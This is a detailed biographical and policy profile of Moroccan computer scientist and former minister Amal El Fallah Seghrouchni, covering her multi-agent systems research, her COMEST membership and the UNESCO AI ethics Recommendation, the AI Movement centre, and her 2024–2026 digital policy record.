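# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni on AI ethics, UNESCO standards and Moroccan digital policy

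## From multi-agent research to public office: the scientific work

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who worked for three decades on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies many programs acting together. She was Morocco's Minister Delegate for Digital Transition and Administrative Reform from October 2024 to October 2026. She took her doctorate at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, which merged into Sorbonne University in 2018, and became a professor at Sorbonne University. Abu Dhabi University's biography, *H.E. Mrs. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, also lists a habilitation, the French qualification for directing research, from Sorbonne Paris Nord University. She worked at LIP6, a large computer science laboratory in Paris that belongs to both Sorbonne University and CNRS, the French national research body.

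She also sat on COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, and headed AI Movement, an AI centre in Rabat. UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* dates her appointment as minister to 23 October 2024. She had been publishing research since 1993.

### Agents without a controller

In this field, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings, pursues goals and acts without step-by-step instructions. In a multi-agent system, several agents cooperate, negotiate or compete, and no single program controls the whole.

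In a house where separate agents control a car charger, a water heater and a washing machine, the mains supply may be able to carry only two of them at once. Each agent has a goal, such as a full battery by seven in the morning, and has access to the electricity tariff. The fuse blows if all three pick the cheapest hour, and it still blows an hour later if they all detect the overload and postpone by an hour.

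A central controller would set a timetable. Without a controller, each agent has its own goal and only partial information about the others' goals. Messages arrive late, and an agreement made at ten o'clock may be useless by midnight because somebody came home early. The agents also cannot simply try every combination. Three appliances with 24 possible starting hours each have 13,824 joint schedules, and ten have about 63 trillion.

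### Plans that open other plans

El Fallah Seghrouchni's early work with the theorist Serge Haddad dealt with this problem at the level of plans. *Multi-Agent Planning*, a 2012 chapter she wrote with her doctoral student Adnan Hashmi, explains that agents sharing an environment have to coordinate their plans as well as make them, which requires a good notation for plans and an efficient way of interacting. In 1996, she and Haddad proposed the recursive Petri net as the notation.

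An ordinary Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition *t* can fire when every place *p* holds at least Pre(*p*,*t*) tokens. Firing removes those tokens and adds Post(*p*,*t*) tokens to each place, so the count changes from *m*(*p*) to *m*(*p*) − Pre(*p*,*t*) + Post(*p*,*t*). The distribution of tokens, called the marking, shows how far the plan has progressed. Several transitions can be ready to fire at once, so Petri nets suit activities that run in parallel.

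A recursive Petri net has elementary transitions, which fire as before, and abstract transitions, which split this single event in two. An abstract transition first removes its input tokens and opens a new net with its own starting marking. The new net closes only when it reaches a final marking, and the transition then adds its output tokens to the net above.

In the house, the charger's plan might contain the abstract step "charge the car", which leads from the place "plugged in" to the place "charged". When the step fires, the token leaves "plugged in" and a sub-plan opens with one token in "slot needed". The elementary step "reserve an hour" moves that token to "slot held", and another, "draw current", moves it to "done", which is the final marking. The sub-plan then closes and a token appears in "charged". Until then, steps that depend on a charged car cannot begin, but other branches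 of the charger's plan can continue. If "reserve an hour" requires a negotiation with the water heater, the designer can make it abstract too, and a third net opens below the second, so the state of the whole plan is a tree of nets.

The formalism included operations for transforming plans. Refinement replaces a step with a sub-plan, abstraction does the reverse, and merging combines the plans of different agents. The notation can also easily represent a shared resource. For example, a place with two tokens can stand for the capacity of the mains, and each heavy appliance must take a token before it starts and return it afterwards.

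Others took the theory further. In *Recursive Petri nets*, Haddad and Poitrenaud (2007) proved that recursive nets can model some patterns of process creation and deletion that ordinary Petri nets cannot. They also noted that, in all such work, a more expressive model tends to be harder to check. *Dynamic Recursive Petri Nets* (2020) identifies two limits of the original model, one of which matters for planning. A sub-plan's starting marking depends only on the transition that opened it, not on the current marking of the plan above. The charging sub-plan would therefore start the same way with a battery at 10 per cent or at 60, unless the designer wrote a separate abstract step for each case.

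### CLAIM, a language for agents that move

El Fallah Seghrouchni and Alexandru Suna, whose doctorate she supervised, designed CLAIM, a programming language for writing programs that carry out plans. *CLAIM* (El Fallah-Seghrouchni and Suna, 2004) introduced the language, and the fullest account is a book chapter, *CLAIM and SyMPA* (El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna, 2005). SyMPA is the software platform on which CLAIM programs run.

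A CLAIM agent has a name, a knowledge base, a list of goals, a queue of incoming messages, a set of capabilities, a set of running processes and a list of sub-agents. It also has an authority, the agent that created it, and a parent, the agent that currently contains it. The parent changes whenever the agent moves, but the authority stays the same and helps SyMPA authenticate the agent.

Agents act mainly through capabilities, each of which consists of a message that activates it, a condition, a process to run and its expected effects. An agent can use capabilities forwards or backwards. Working forwards, it takes a message from the queue, finds the capabilities that the message activates, checks their conditions and runs their processes. Working backwards, it takes a goal, finds a capability whose effects include that goal, and checks the condition. If the condition is an effect that the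 agent has yet to achieve, the agent adds that effect to its list of goals. If the effect belongs to another agent, the first agent sends that agent a request.

The nesting comes from the ambient calculus, a mathematical theory of mobile processes in which computation happens inside bounded places. An agent can enter a neighbour that has the same parent, leave its own parent, or move directly into an agent elsewhere. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna made each of these operations require permission, which is granted by default, though a programmer can write an agent that refuses it. An agent can also "open" one of its sub-agents. This dissolves the boundary and transfers the sub-agent's knowledge, capabilities, processes and sub-agents to the parent. An agent can therefore gain abilities while it runs that its programmer did not give it.

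To move an agent to another computer, SyMPA saves the agent's state, encrypts it, sends it over the network and resumes the agent's CLAIM processes where they stopped. CLAIM agents can also call procedures written in Java, a general-purpose language, but these start again from the beginning on arrival.

El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna illustrate all this with a village from a strategy game. A Creator agent stands for the village, and Site agents on other computers hold wood, stone and food. The program runs as follows:

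1. The Creator's only initial process sends it the message *findSites*. The matching capability has no condition, so it runs at once. It asks every Site agent for its name, waits for the answers, which go into the knowledge base, and then sends the Creator a new message, *initSearch*.
2. *initSearch* activates the capability *createSeeker*, which has a condition: a Java function must confirm that the village has enough resources. If it does, the Creator makes a new agent of the class Seeker.
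3. The Creator goes through its knowledge base, sends the Seeker a *tell* message for each known site, and finally sends it the message *seek*.
4. The Seeker picks a site that it has not visited, executes *move*, and so becomes a sub-agent of that Site on another computer. There it asks what resources are available.
5. The Seeker sends the Creator a request for help. The Creator supplies a Woodcutter, a Miner and a Hunter, which travel to the site, gather their resource, bring it back to the village and wait for the next call. The Seeker meanwhile moves on.

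Even this small program can fail. Under CLAIM's rules, a message whose condition fails leaves the queue without changing the agent. If the village is short of resources when *initSearch* arrives, the search never starts unless the programmer has arranged for another attempt. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna discuss a related difficulty, in which one agent is about to enter a second as the second is about to leave their common parent. Both operations succeed if the entry happens first, but if the departure happens first, the agent trying to enter is left waiting for a neighbour that may never return. They decline to call this a deadlock because the neighbour might come back. That is fair as a definition, but the waiting agent may still never run its next instruction.

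They gave the language exact rules of execution so that programs could eventually be verified, and described those rules as only a first step. In modest practical tests, they ran up to 30 agents on one computer, each with its own graphical window, and spread applications over up to ten computers. SyMPA's central system had trouble handling large numbers of messages at first. The applications included electronic markets, a network of digital libraries and a model of the coffee trade in Veracruz, Mexico. These show that the language could express a wide range of problems, but the chapter gives no measured comparison with other ways of programming them.

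### From theories of agents to usable languages

CLAIM was one of several attempts to provide better tools for programming agents. By the early 2000s, researchers had plenty of theory about agents, including logics of belief, desire and intention for specifying exactly what an agent ought to do, but far fewer tools for programming one. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna wrote that languages and tools supporting the key concepts "remained at an embryonic stage". A team would design its system in terms of goals and beliefs and then build it from ordinary Java objects, which contain neither, so nobody could easily tell whether the program matched the design.

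The ProMAS (Programming Multi-Agent Systems) workshops addressed this problem from 2003. dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, lists El Fallah Seghrouchni as co-editor of all five ProMAS volumes from 2003 to 2007. She also edited two books with Rafael Bordini, Mehdi Dastani and Jürgen Dix, *Multi-Agent Programming: Languages, Platforms and Applications* (2005) and *Multi-Agent Programming: Languages, Tools and Applications* (2009). In the 2005 book, the chapters on individual languages follow a common set of headings, from syntax, semantics and verification to documentation, standards, portability and applications. This format would show if a language had an elegant logic but no installable software.

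It is doubtful how far CLAIM closed the gap, and the most direct criticism came from El Fallah Seghrouchni's own collaborators. *S-CLAIM* (Benea, 2012), a presentation of the language's successor, credited CLAIM with uniting intelligent and mobile agents in one framework, but said that its syntax was complex and hard to follow, that it used a lot of computing resources and that it could not run on a network of mixed devices. CLAIM also lacked planning. *Temporal Planning in Dynamic Environments for CLAIM Agents*, the description of a doctoral project under El Fallah Seghrouchni's direction, noted that most agent languages did not support planning, and that an agent acting without a plan can leave itself unable to reach its goal. Hashmi's 2012 thesis combined an agent language with planning over time, bringing together the two lines of El Fallah Seghrouchni's research.

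### Agents in rooms and cities

Mixed devices mattered because the research had turned to ambient intelligence, in which many small computers in homes, offices and public spaces respond to the people there. El Fallah Seghrouchni worked on this with Andrei Olaru, who completed a doctorate under her supervision in 2011, and Adina Florea, a computer scientist in Bucharest. The central difficulty is context. A program can respond sensibly to a request to "show the document" only if it has information about who is asking, which room they are in, and what screens are there.

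CLAIM's nesting offered a way to handle this, and *S-CLAIM* (Baljak, Benea and colleagues, 2012) used the hierarchy of agents to represent context. Suppose a meeting room has an agent, with the projector's agent inside it. When a visitor walks in, the agent on the visitor's phone also moves into the room's agent. CLAIM lets an agent address a message to "parent", which for the phone's agent now means the room's agent, so the phone doesn't need a map of the building or a list of addresses. When the visitor leaves, the phone's agent loses that parent and the context that came with it. Olaru, Florea and El Fallah Seghrouchni worked on a complementary idea, in which graphs describe a situation and agents look for patterns in them.

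S-CLAIM was lighter than its predecessor. It ran on JADE, a widely used Java framework for agents, and could work on mobile devices and connect to other software through web services. Baljak and colleagues supported it with a scenario and a demonstration in a smart room. In 2015 Olaru, Florea, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Marius-Tudor Benea followed with tATAmI, a platform for developing and deploying such applications. A smart-room demonstration shows that the parts work together in one room, but it is weak evidence about a whole building, let alone a city, where thousands of agents would enter and leave at once and many of their owners would have reasons not to share their context. El Fallah Seghrouchni addressed parts of that larger problem in separate papers on keeping a household's devices private (2016) and on regulating city traffic with cooperating agents (2019 and 2020).

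### Agents under rules

El Fallah Seghrouchni's research includes little on ethical agents, despite her later work at UNESCO. By March 2025, dblp listed 200 of her publications, none with "ethic" in the title. The closest are papers from 2005 and 2006 about agents that check their own conduct, which she wrote with Patrick Taillibert and the doctoral student Caroline Chopinaud.

The problem was safety in the engineering sense. Chopinaud's 2007 thesis, *Contrôle de l'Emergence de Comportements dans les Systèmes d'Agents Cognitifs Autonomes*, starts from the observation that unforeseen and possibly harmful behaviour can emerge in a multi-agent system, both from the interplay between the agents and from the autonomy of each one. Industry would not adopt such systems without grounds for trusting them, and testing beforehand cannot supply those grounds alone. Chopinaud, El Fallah-Seghrouchni and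 Taillibert argued in *Automatic generation of self-controlled autonomous agents* (2005) that a system that passes may still fail in a configuration nobody tried.

Their remedy was to keep checking the agent while it runs. The developer writes the agent's ordinary program and, separately, a set of laws it must obey. A generator then inserts probes into the program at the events named in the laws. During execution, an observer compares those events with the laws so that the agent can detect a breach and correct its own behaviour. For the laws, Chopinaud, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Taillibert (2006) drew on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the house from the earlier example, a law might forbid the charger to draw current while two other appliances are running, and the generator would place a probe at the instruction that switches the current on.

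Chopinaud and colleagues' summaries of their method cover how to detect a breach, but include no rule for choosing between laws that conflict. Other researchers address such conflicts directly in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), where a moral problem has three parts: a set of values, each a logical formula about how events unfold over time; a theory of what actions do; and a starting state. A conflict exists when no plan satisfies all the values. For example, a robot may have the values "do not harm humans" and "do not leave doors open" when somebody can escape a fire only through a door that has to stay open. The robot must work out which subsets of its values it can satisfy together, and then choose among them.

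*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a system called ETHAN, in which a planner labels each candidate plan with the ethical principles it affects. The agent then ranks the plans by the principles they violate, using a policy that someone has to write for the context. The designers could verify by computer that the agent picks a plan that breaks a principle only when every other option is worse. This check shows that the agent follows the policy, but it doesn't test whether the policy is a good one.

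Other researchers at LIP6 worked explicitly on machine ethics. In *Cadre Déclaratif Modulaire pour Représenter et Appliquer des Principes Éthiques*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) built a logical framework in which an agent can reason with several ethical theories. Gauvain Bourgne had earlier written with El Fallah Seghrouchni about groups of agents that learn together, but she did not co-write the 2017 paper.

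### The LIP6 team and the turn to language models

She also influenced the field by building a research team and supervising doctoral students. Abu Dhabi University credits her with creating the multi-agent team at LIP6, leading it for 15 years, and directing 35 doctoral dissertations. LIP6 lists at least 25 of those students on its page. Faouzi (2024), in *Morocco's AI Trailblazer*, mentions others at Paris Dauphine University, which may account for the difference. Nearly all of the 24 books in the same profile are edited volumes and conference proceedings. In 2020 she was general chair of AAMAS, the main international conference on agents.

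Agentic AI now refers to AI systems, mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks in many steps, alone or in groups. A programmer wrote every capability and condition of a CLAIM agent by hand, and could trace an action back to a rule. A language-model agent's behaviour comes from training and from instructions in ordinary language, so it can take on far more varied work, but there is no such list of rules to inspect. An expert interviewed by the telecoms company Orange said that systems of many such agents are typically uncontrollable, with emergent behaviour that is very hard to model mathematically. Chopinaud's thesis addressed a similar worry in 2007 about much simpler programs.

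El Fallah Seghrouchni's own publications also shifted towards deep learning in the 2020s, according to the CSauthors bibliography *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, with papers on detecting drones and on decoding text from brain recordings. A paper from July 2025, when she was minister, is about defending language models against logit manipulation, an attack that tampers with the scores a model uses to pick its next word.

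## Writing ethics standards at UNESCO and building an AI centre in Rabat

In March 2020, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, appointed El Fallah Seghrouchni to COMEST, its ethics commission. She was leading the multi-agent team at LIP6 at the time, and UNESCO was starting to draft a worldwide standard on the ethics of AI.

### A seat on COMEST

COMEST gives advice and cannot make rules. Under UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), its tasks are to advise the organisation on its ethics programme, provide a forum for exchanging ideas, detect early signs of risk and advise decision-makers. Sorbonne University (2020) described it as a body of eighteen scholars from science, law, philosophy, culture and politics, whom UNESCO's director-general appoints in their individual capacity. El Fallah Seghrouchni therefore represented neither Morocco nor France. Eleven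 more members represent bodies such as UNESCO's international science programmes ex officio. Sydnes explains in *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders* that the commission mainly produces reports, which go to the General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states.

El Fallah Seghrouchni's term on COMEST, UNESCO's ethics commission, ran from 2020 to 2023, according to *Morocco's Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Joins UNESCO Ethics Commission* (Hatim, 2020). *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a biography of her from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, calls her a member, as does Abu Dhabi University. On the available evidence, she was never the chair. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, became chair in 2019 and still held the post when the University of Amsterdam named him rector in 2022. By 2024 the chair was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University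 of Pretoria, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

The UN advisory body was a separate panel on the international governance of AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem sat on it, but El Fallah Seghrouchni is not on the UN's list of members.

COMEST's work in those years went well beyond AI. In spring 2020 it issued a joint statement with UNESCO's bioethics committee on the ethics of the COVID-19 pandemic. It later turned to climate engineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. UNESCO (2023) catalogued a 29-page COMEST document dated 21 August 2023, and the commission's report on climate engineering built on its earlier work on ethical principles for climate change. COMEST issues such texts as a body, so they are poor evidence of any one member's views.

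### From a study to a standard

The work on AI had begun before she arrived. In 2019 COMEST published its *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered AI's effects on UNESCO's fields, such as education, science, culture and the media. The commission recommended that UNESCO write an international standard and proposed general principles for it, including human rights, inclusiveness, explainability and accountability. The University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* describes the study as the background to the General Conference's decision to go ahead with the standard.

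UNESCO chose to set its AI standard through a recommendation rather than a convention, the other main route its constitution offers. A recommendation needs only a simple majority in the General Conference, while a convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. States do not ratify a recommendation, but their governments must submit it to their competent national authorities, normally within a year, and report on what they have done about it.

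The General Conference gave its approval in November 2019. The director-general, Audrey Azoulay, then appointed 24 experts to write the text, as IEN Europe reported. Their draft followed a study by COMEST. The pandemic forced the group to work online, and IFACCA (2020), an international federation of arts councils, reported that the experts produced a first version between the end of March and the beginning of May 2020. They revised it after a public consultation. Governments' technical and legal specialists negotiated the wording in 2021, and UNESCO's member states adopted the final text that November.

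El Fallah Seghrouchni's documented role in this sequence is small. She joined COMEST, UNESCO's ethics commission, after it had published the study, and was a member while an expert group chaired by Ruttkamp-Bloem, and then governments, wrote the Recommendation. The UN's biographies of Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist, and Yi Zeng, an AI researcher in Beijing, mention their work with the expert group. El Fallah Seghrouchni's HCSS biography is detailed enough to include an award nomination but lists no seat in the group, so she probably did not have one, though the omission is not proof.

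### What the Recommendation asks for

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs. It begins with four values (paragraphs 13 to 24): human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow (25 to 47), including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. The longest part (48 to 130) applies these to eleven policy areas, from data and education to health and work.

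Under paragraph 26, a ministry that wants software to flag suspicious benefit claims should first justify using AI at all. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and rest on rigorous science. If a decision would be hard to reverse, as could well be true of stopping a family's only income, a human should make the final determination. Under paragraph 38, claimants should be told that an algorithm played a part in the decision, have access to the reasons for it, and be able to put their case to a member of staff with the power to correct it.

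Paragraph 26 also contains the Recommendation's best-known limit, that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their general conduct and treating them better or worse in unrelated parts of life as a result. The Recommendation defines neither term, so people can dispute what the limit covers. The ministry could argue that its software scores claims, not people. A police force could argue that a city-wide network of face-recognition cameras is targeted because it searches only for people on a list, even though the cameras scan every passer-by.

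Under paragraphs 35 and 36, on human oversight, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system can be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity at every stage of the system's life. People may hand over control in limited contexts for efficiency, but they remain responsible for that choice, and as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions to a machine. Under paragraph 68, states should not give AI systems legal personality, so a company could not shift the blame for an accident on to its software.

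This is harder to apply when several agents act together. In the house described earlier, the car charger, water heater and washing machine might come from three manufacturers. Each agent could work as its maker intended, and the fuse could still blow because of how they interacted. Paragraph 42 assigns responsibility to the people and organisations involved according to their role in the system's life cycle. This means someone is responsible, but it doesn't settle how to divide the cost among three manufacturers, an installer and a householder. National liability law would have to do that.

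The Recommendation relies on two tools. The first is ethical impact assessment (paragraphs 50 to 53). An organisation tries to identify a system's benefits and risks, including its effects on human rights, vulnerable groups, labour and the environment, and sets out how it will prevent or monitor harm. For the benefits software, assessors might ask whether the training data came from districts that inspectors had visited unusually often. If so, the system could flag people in those districts for innocent mistakes that went unnoticed elsewhere. Under the Recommendation, governments should set out a procedure for these assessments, particularly for public authorities.

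The second tool, readiness assessment, examines a whole country. In paragraph 49 UNESCO committed to developing a method for it, because member states start from very different positions. The method it published in 2023 covers five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. A country might find it has a good data protection law but no regulator with the staff to inspect an algorithm, or a national AI strategy but poor internet access outside the cities. The assessment produces a national report with recommendations for the government. Morocco took part in this programme.

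### A standard that binds nobody

The main objection to the Recommendation is that governments don't have to obey it. It typically uses the verb "should", no court enforces it, and states aren't fined for ignoring it. China was among the states that adopted the sentence on mass surveillance, yet it operates one of the world's largest public surveillance systems. A rule looks weak if such a government can endorse it without changing its practice. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits certain forms of social scoring and imposes heavy fines for violations.

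Defenders of the Recommendation reply that it was meant to give governments a common starting point, not to work like a criminal law. The readiness assessment shows governments what is missing, and national parliaments can then make binding rules. UNESCO often cites Chile, which completed a readiness assessment and whose government presented an updated AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024. But Chile already had a national AI policy, so the assessment may have shaped and sped up its plans more than it prompted them.

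In Industrie du Maroc's *Interview with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, which took place two months before she became minister, El Fallah Seghrouchni named cognitive manipulation and harm to human dignity as her main ethical concerns and called the UNESCO framework one of the most ambitious in the field. She also gave a more commercial reason for following international rules, saying that Morocco had to comply with international standards, especially so that it could export its products. A Moroccan company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European requirements whatever the law at home. But this incentive does little to restrain a ministry that buys surveillance software for its own use, which is the kind of case where a non-binding text is weakest.

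The reply is therefore convincing for governments that want to regulate AI but lack the expertise, and much less convincing for governments that don't want to regulate it. Even for a willing government, the standard has little force until a parliament turns it into law. Morocco had not done this when El Fallah Seghrouchni took office, and Digital X.0, the framework law her ministry later prepared, had still not been adopted in July 2026.

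### AI Movement

AI Movement, in full the International Centre for Artificial Intelligence of Morocco, belongs to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University. El Fallah Seghrouchni was its executive president. In the 2024 interview she set out seven "pillars" of its work:

1. research and development, with projects in sectors such as agriculture, health, finance and banking
2. training, from executive master's programmes to courses for children aged 8 to 14
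3. innovation, by encouraging projects that could become start-ups
4. knowledge transfer, to familiarise the public with AI and help companies use it
5. strategic studies of where AI is heading
6. field studies of local needs in Morocco and the rest of Africa
7. national and international partnerships

El Fallah Seghrouchni told Industrie du Maroc that Morocco's main difficulty was a shortage of qualified people. The centre was teaching students up to doctoral level, but there were too few senior specialists to mentor them. This shortage is slow to fix, because a new master's programme produces graduates in two years, while experienced research leaders take perhaps ten. She also mentioned poor internet access in rural areas and public fears about jobs and personal data.

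The most concrete project she described was Tarjwomen, a tool that lets rural women who cannot read understand written documents. Without it, a woman who receives a letter from a bank or public office would have to show it to a relative or neighbour, so the tool could give her some privacy as well as information. It could also mislead her if it gets a date or a sum of money wrong, because she has no easy way to check the answer against the page. If the tool needs an internet connection, poor connectivity would also be an obstacle, since El Fallah Seghrouchni herself said that access is poorest where these women live.

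She also described AI that could help patients interpret prescriptions and help farmers match water and fertiliser to their soil and crops, but as possibilities, not finished products. The centre had also carried out a study called Industry X.0, on how manufacturers could use AI and related technologies to stay competitive. She gave no figures in the interview for people trained, start-ups founded or women using Tarjwomen. The interview is therefore good evidence of the centre's aims but offers little basis for judging how well it was achieving them.

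Under her leadership, AI Movement became a UNESCO category 2 centre with responsibility for AI in Africa. A category 2 centre works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it. The host country proposes the centre and arranges its funding, and UNESCO's General Conference approves the designation. The status brought AI Movement international recognition but no regulatory power, and other African states are not obliged to follow its advice.

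In the same period, King Mohammed VI appointed her to Morocco's High Council of Education, Training and Scientific Research for 2022 to 2027, and she served as an expert for a UNESCO project on AI and the future of learning. She also became a commissioner on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, whose subject includes the life-and-death decisions addressed in paragraph 36 of the Recommendation. After she entered government, she moved from executive president of AI Movement to honorary president, according to the UN Global Compact.

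## Two years in government: plans, programmes and an unfinished law

El Fallah Seghrouchni entered the government on 23 October 2024 as a minister delegate responsible for digital transition and administrative reform. A minister delegate in Morocco runs part of the work of a more senior member of the government, in this case the Head of Government, Aziz Akhannouch.

Digital transition covered online services, the technology industry and AI policy. Administrative reform covered how the state works, including its procedures, staff skills, and how much local offices can decide without asking Rabat. The two depend on each other, because an online form saves little time if the office processing it still requires the same paper certificates.

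Other bodies were responsible for much of the work. The Digital Development Agency carries out projects for the ministry, and the data protection commission, CNDP, checks that public bodies and companies respect privacy. The DGSSI, a directorate of the National Defence Administration, handles cybersecurity. The US International Trade Administration's *Morocco Country Commercial Guide*, written for American exporters, lists fragmented institutions and uneven coordination among the obstacles to Morocco's digital reforms.

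### Inherited plans

The government launched its main digital strategy, Digital Morocco 2030, on 25 September 2024, four weeks before El Fallah Seghrouchni took over the post from Ghita Mezzour. It aimed to bring public services together in one portal, attract foreign technology companies and help start-ups grow. Its budget was 11 billion dirhams (about 1.1 billion dollars) for 2024 to 2026. By 2030 the digital economy was to provide 240,000 jobs and add 100 billion dirhams to GDP. The ministry also wanted Morocco to reach the top 50 of the UN's e-government index, where it ranked 90th in 2024.

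El Fallah Seghrouchni also inherited the cloud decree, No. 2-24-921, which is dated 22 October 2024, the day before her term began. It sets the conditions under which organisations with sensitive systems may use cloud services, which are computing and storage rented over the internet. The decree builds on a 2020 law that made the DGSSI responsible for protecting critical information systems. According to Nindohost, a hosting company, an order of 1 August 2025 added the detailed requirements. That order came during her term, but the field was mainly the DGSSI's responsibility.

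Growth in offshoring, in which foreign companies buy services from staff in Morocco, also began before she took office. In an interview in TelQuel Impact's supplement *Comment le Maroc veut bâtir sa confiance numérique* (2025), she said that offshoring exports had reached 26.2 billion dirhams in 2024, up 29.9 per cent on 2022, and that the sector had created more than 18,500 jobs between 2022 and 2024. She was minister for ten weeks of that period. Her own contribution was a new package of incentives for 2026 to 2030, which renewed tax breaks and introduced bonuses for hiring and training. The figures are the government's own, published in a supplement that the ministry and CNDP co-produced.

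### From a conference to a roadmap

In May 2025, she told Parliament about her own AI programme. She planned a directorate for AI, a regional hub with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), a network of research centres in Morocco's 12 regions, two training programmes for young people and a national conference. Kassouwi (2025), in *Morocco Anchors ‘Digital 2030’ Strategy in AI*, pointed out that many of these were still plans, and that their success would depend on how well the government carried them out.

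The conference came first, opening in Salé on 1 July 2025 with a speech in which El Fallah Seghrouchni called for Digital Morocco 2030 to be realigned towards full use of AI, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco’s Deputy Minister Stresses AI Integration as Key to National Sovereignty*. The participants recommended using AI to improve public services and manage vital resources, building data centres with high computing capacity, and producing and exporting AI tools instead of only importing them. وغزو (2026) reported in *السغروشني تكشف تفاصيل مشروع قانون الإدارة الرقمية ومبادرات الذكاء الاصطناعي* that she listed these recommendations, and what the ministry had done since, in a written answer to a member of parliament in June 2026.

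The main result was a roadmap called "AI Made in Morocco", which the ministry presented on 12 January 2026. Its main target is for AI to contribute 100 billion dirhams to GDP and create 50,000 jobs by 2030, according to iAfrica, a technology news site. This is very ambitious, since 100 billion dirhams is about 6 per cent of Morocco's GDP of roughly 1.6 trillion, and the entire technology sector contributes 6.8 per cent by the finance ministry's count. The target also works out at 2 million dirhams for each new job, far more than a typical Moroccan worker produces. It makes sense only if it includes gains in farms, factories and offices that use AI, which are hard to measure. In Digital Morocco 2030, the government had already promised the same 100 billion dirhams from the whole digital economy, and it is unclear whether the AI contribution is part of that sum or additional to it.

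The AI directorate made less progress. Thirteen months after announcing it, she told Parliament that the ministry was still setting it up.

The research centres are called Jazari institutes, after a medieval engineer known for his mechanical devices. In January 2026 the ministry launched the first, Jazari Root, to coordinate the others. At a seminar in Fez, three ministries and several universities signed the founding agreement for another, which is to help manufacturers use AI. In November 2026, three weeks after the handover, her successor Ahmed Rahhou told a parliamentary committee that four institutes were active: Jazari Root, and three for industry, smart cities, and education and technological innovation. "Active" meant that they had held their general assemblies, according to Hespress' *المغرب يتجه نحو تقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي.. رحو يحذر من مخاطر المنع* (2026). Holding an assembly gives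 an institute a legal and administrative existence, but does not show that researchers are working there.

The regional hub, Digital for Sustainable Development, is based in Rabat and is meant to help Arab and African governments design and test digital services. Morocco and UNDP launched it in New York in September 2025 with a budget of 38 million dollars over three years. Morocco's share was 8 million dollars and UNDP's was 1 million in kind, meaning staff or services instead of cash, according to UNDP (2025). UNDP named no source for the remaining 29 million dollars, about three-quarters of the budget.

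The programmes for students and start-ups are easier to check, because the ministry gave numbers for them:

| Programme | Ministry's figures | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral grants | 568 students by 2027, including 150 from 2024–25, at 7,000 dirhams a month for three years | Funded and under way |
| Digital and AI courses in youth centres, ages 8 to 18 | 740 children across the 12 regions in October 2025 | First round delivered |
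| Courses through the football federation, ages 8 to 18 | About 200,000 children | Target; pilots still to come in June 2026 |
| RamadanIA hackathon, 2026 | 4,000 applications, 358 participants, 13 teams with later support | Delivered |
| Support for start-ups at GITEX Africa, a trade fair in Marrakech | More than 200 in 2025, nearly 300 planned for 2026 | 2025 round delivered |

The doctoral grants are probably the most substantial item. They total about 143 million dirhams if every student receives the full three years. They address the shortage of senior specialists that El Fallah Seghrouchni had described at AI Movement. The football programme shows how the press can report a target as an achievement. In November 2025, Njoya (2025) wrote in *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity* that the government had launched a programme to train 200,000 young people.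 Seven months later, the ministry still expected to begin with pilots in the federation's training centres and clubs.

In the same June answer, she reported that Morocco had risen 14 places to 87th in the world in the 2025 index of governments' readiness for AI. Because such an index measures preparation, a new strategy or institution can raise a country's score before the public notices any difference.

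### Agreements with technology companies

The best-known agreement with a foreign AI company was with Mistral AI, the French developer of language models. El Fallah Seghrouchni met its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on 12 September 2025, and by November Njoya was reporting a partnership to set up a laboratory for models in Arabic, Amazigh (the Berber language of Morocco) and other African languages. The ministry gave no budget or opening date for the laboratory in the December supplement.

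Oracle, an American software company, opened a research and development centre in Casablanca in partnership with the ministry, with room for up to 1,000 Moroccan engineers working on cloud and AI products. In May 2024, five months before El Fallah Seghrouchni's appointment, it had already announced two cloud data centres in Morocco, costing about 140 million dollars over five years.

The day before the meeting with Mensch, the ministry and CNDP had signed a memorandum on a national platform built on a large language model. They wanted it to suit Moroccan languages, culture and law, and to serve citizens, companies and public offices. There are signs of work beyond this statement of intent. In November 2026 Rahhou reported 10,000 hours of recordings in Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco, along with about 300 million units of text and 85,000 public documents. Rahhou had been in office three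 weeks, so most of the collecting must have happened under El Fallah Seghrouchni. If the units are tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the text could help adapt an existing model to Moroccan usage. It would be far too little to train a large model from scratch, which takes trillions of tokens. Morocco would then still depend on a foreign company or a freely downloadable model for the underlying technology.

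The largest infrastructure project was a group of data centres at Dakhla, in the disputed territory of Western Sahara, planned to have a capacity of 500 megawatts and run only on renewable power. The partners signed the agreement on 14 November 2025. El Fallah Seghrouchni said the centres would also store data for countries in the Sahel, but did not give a cost or completion date. A year later, Rahhou still described data centres and a sovereign cloud, meaning one under Moroccan control, as projects for the coming years.

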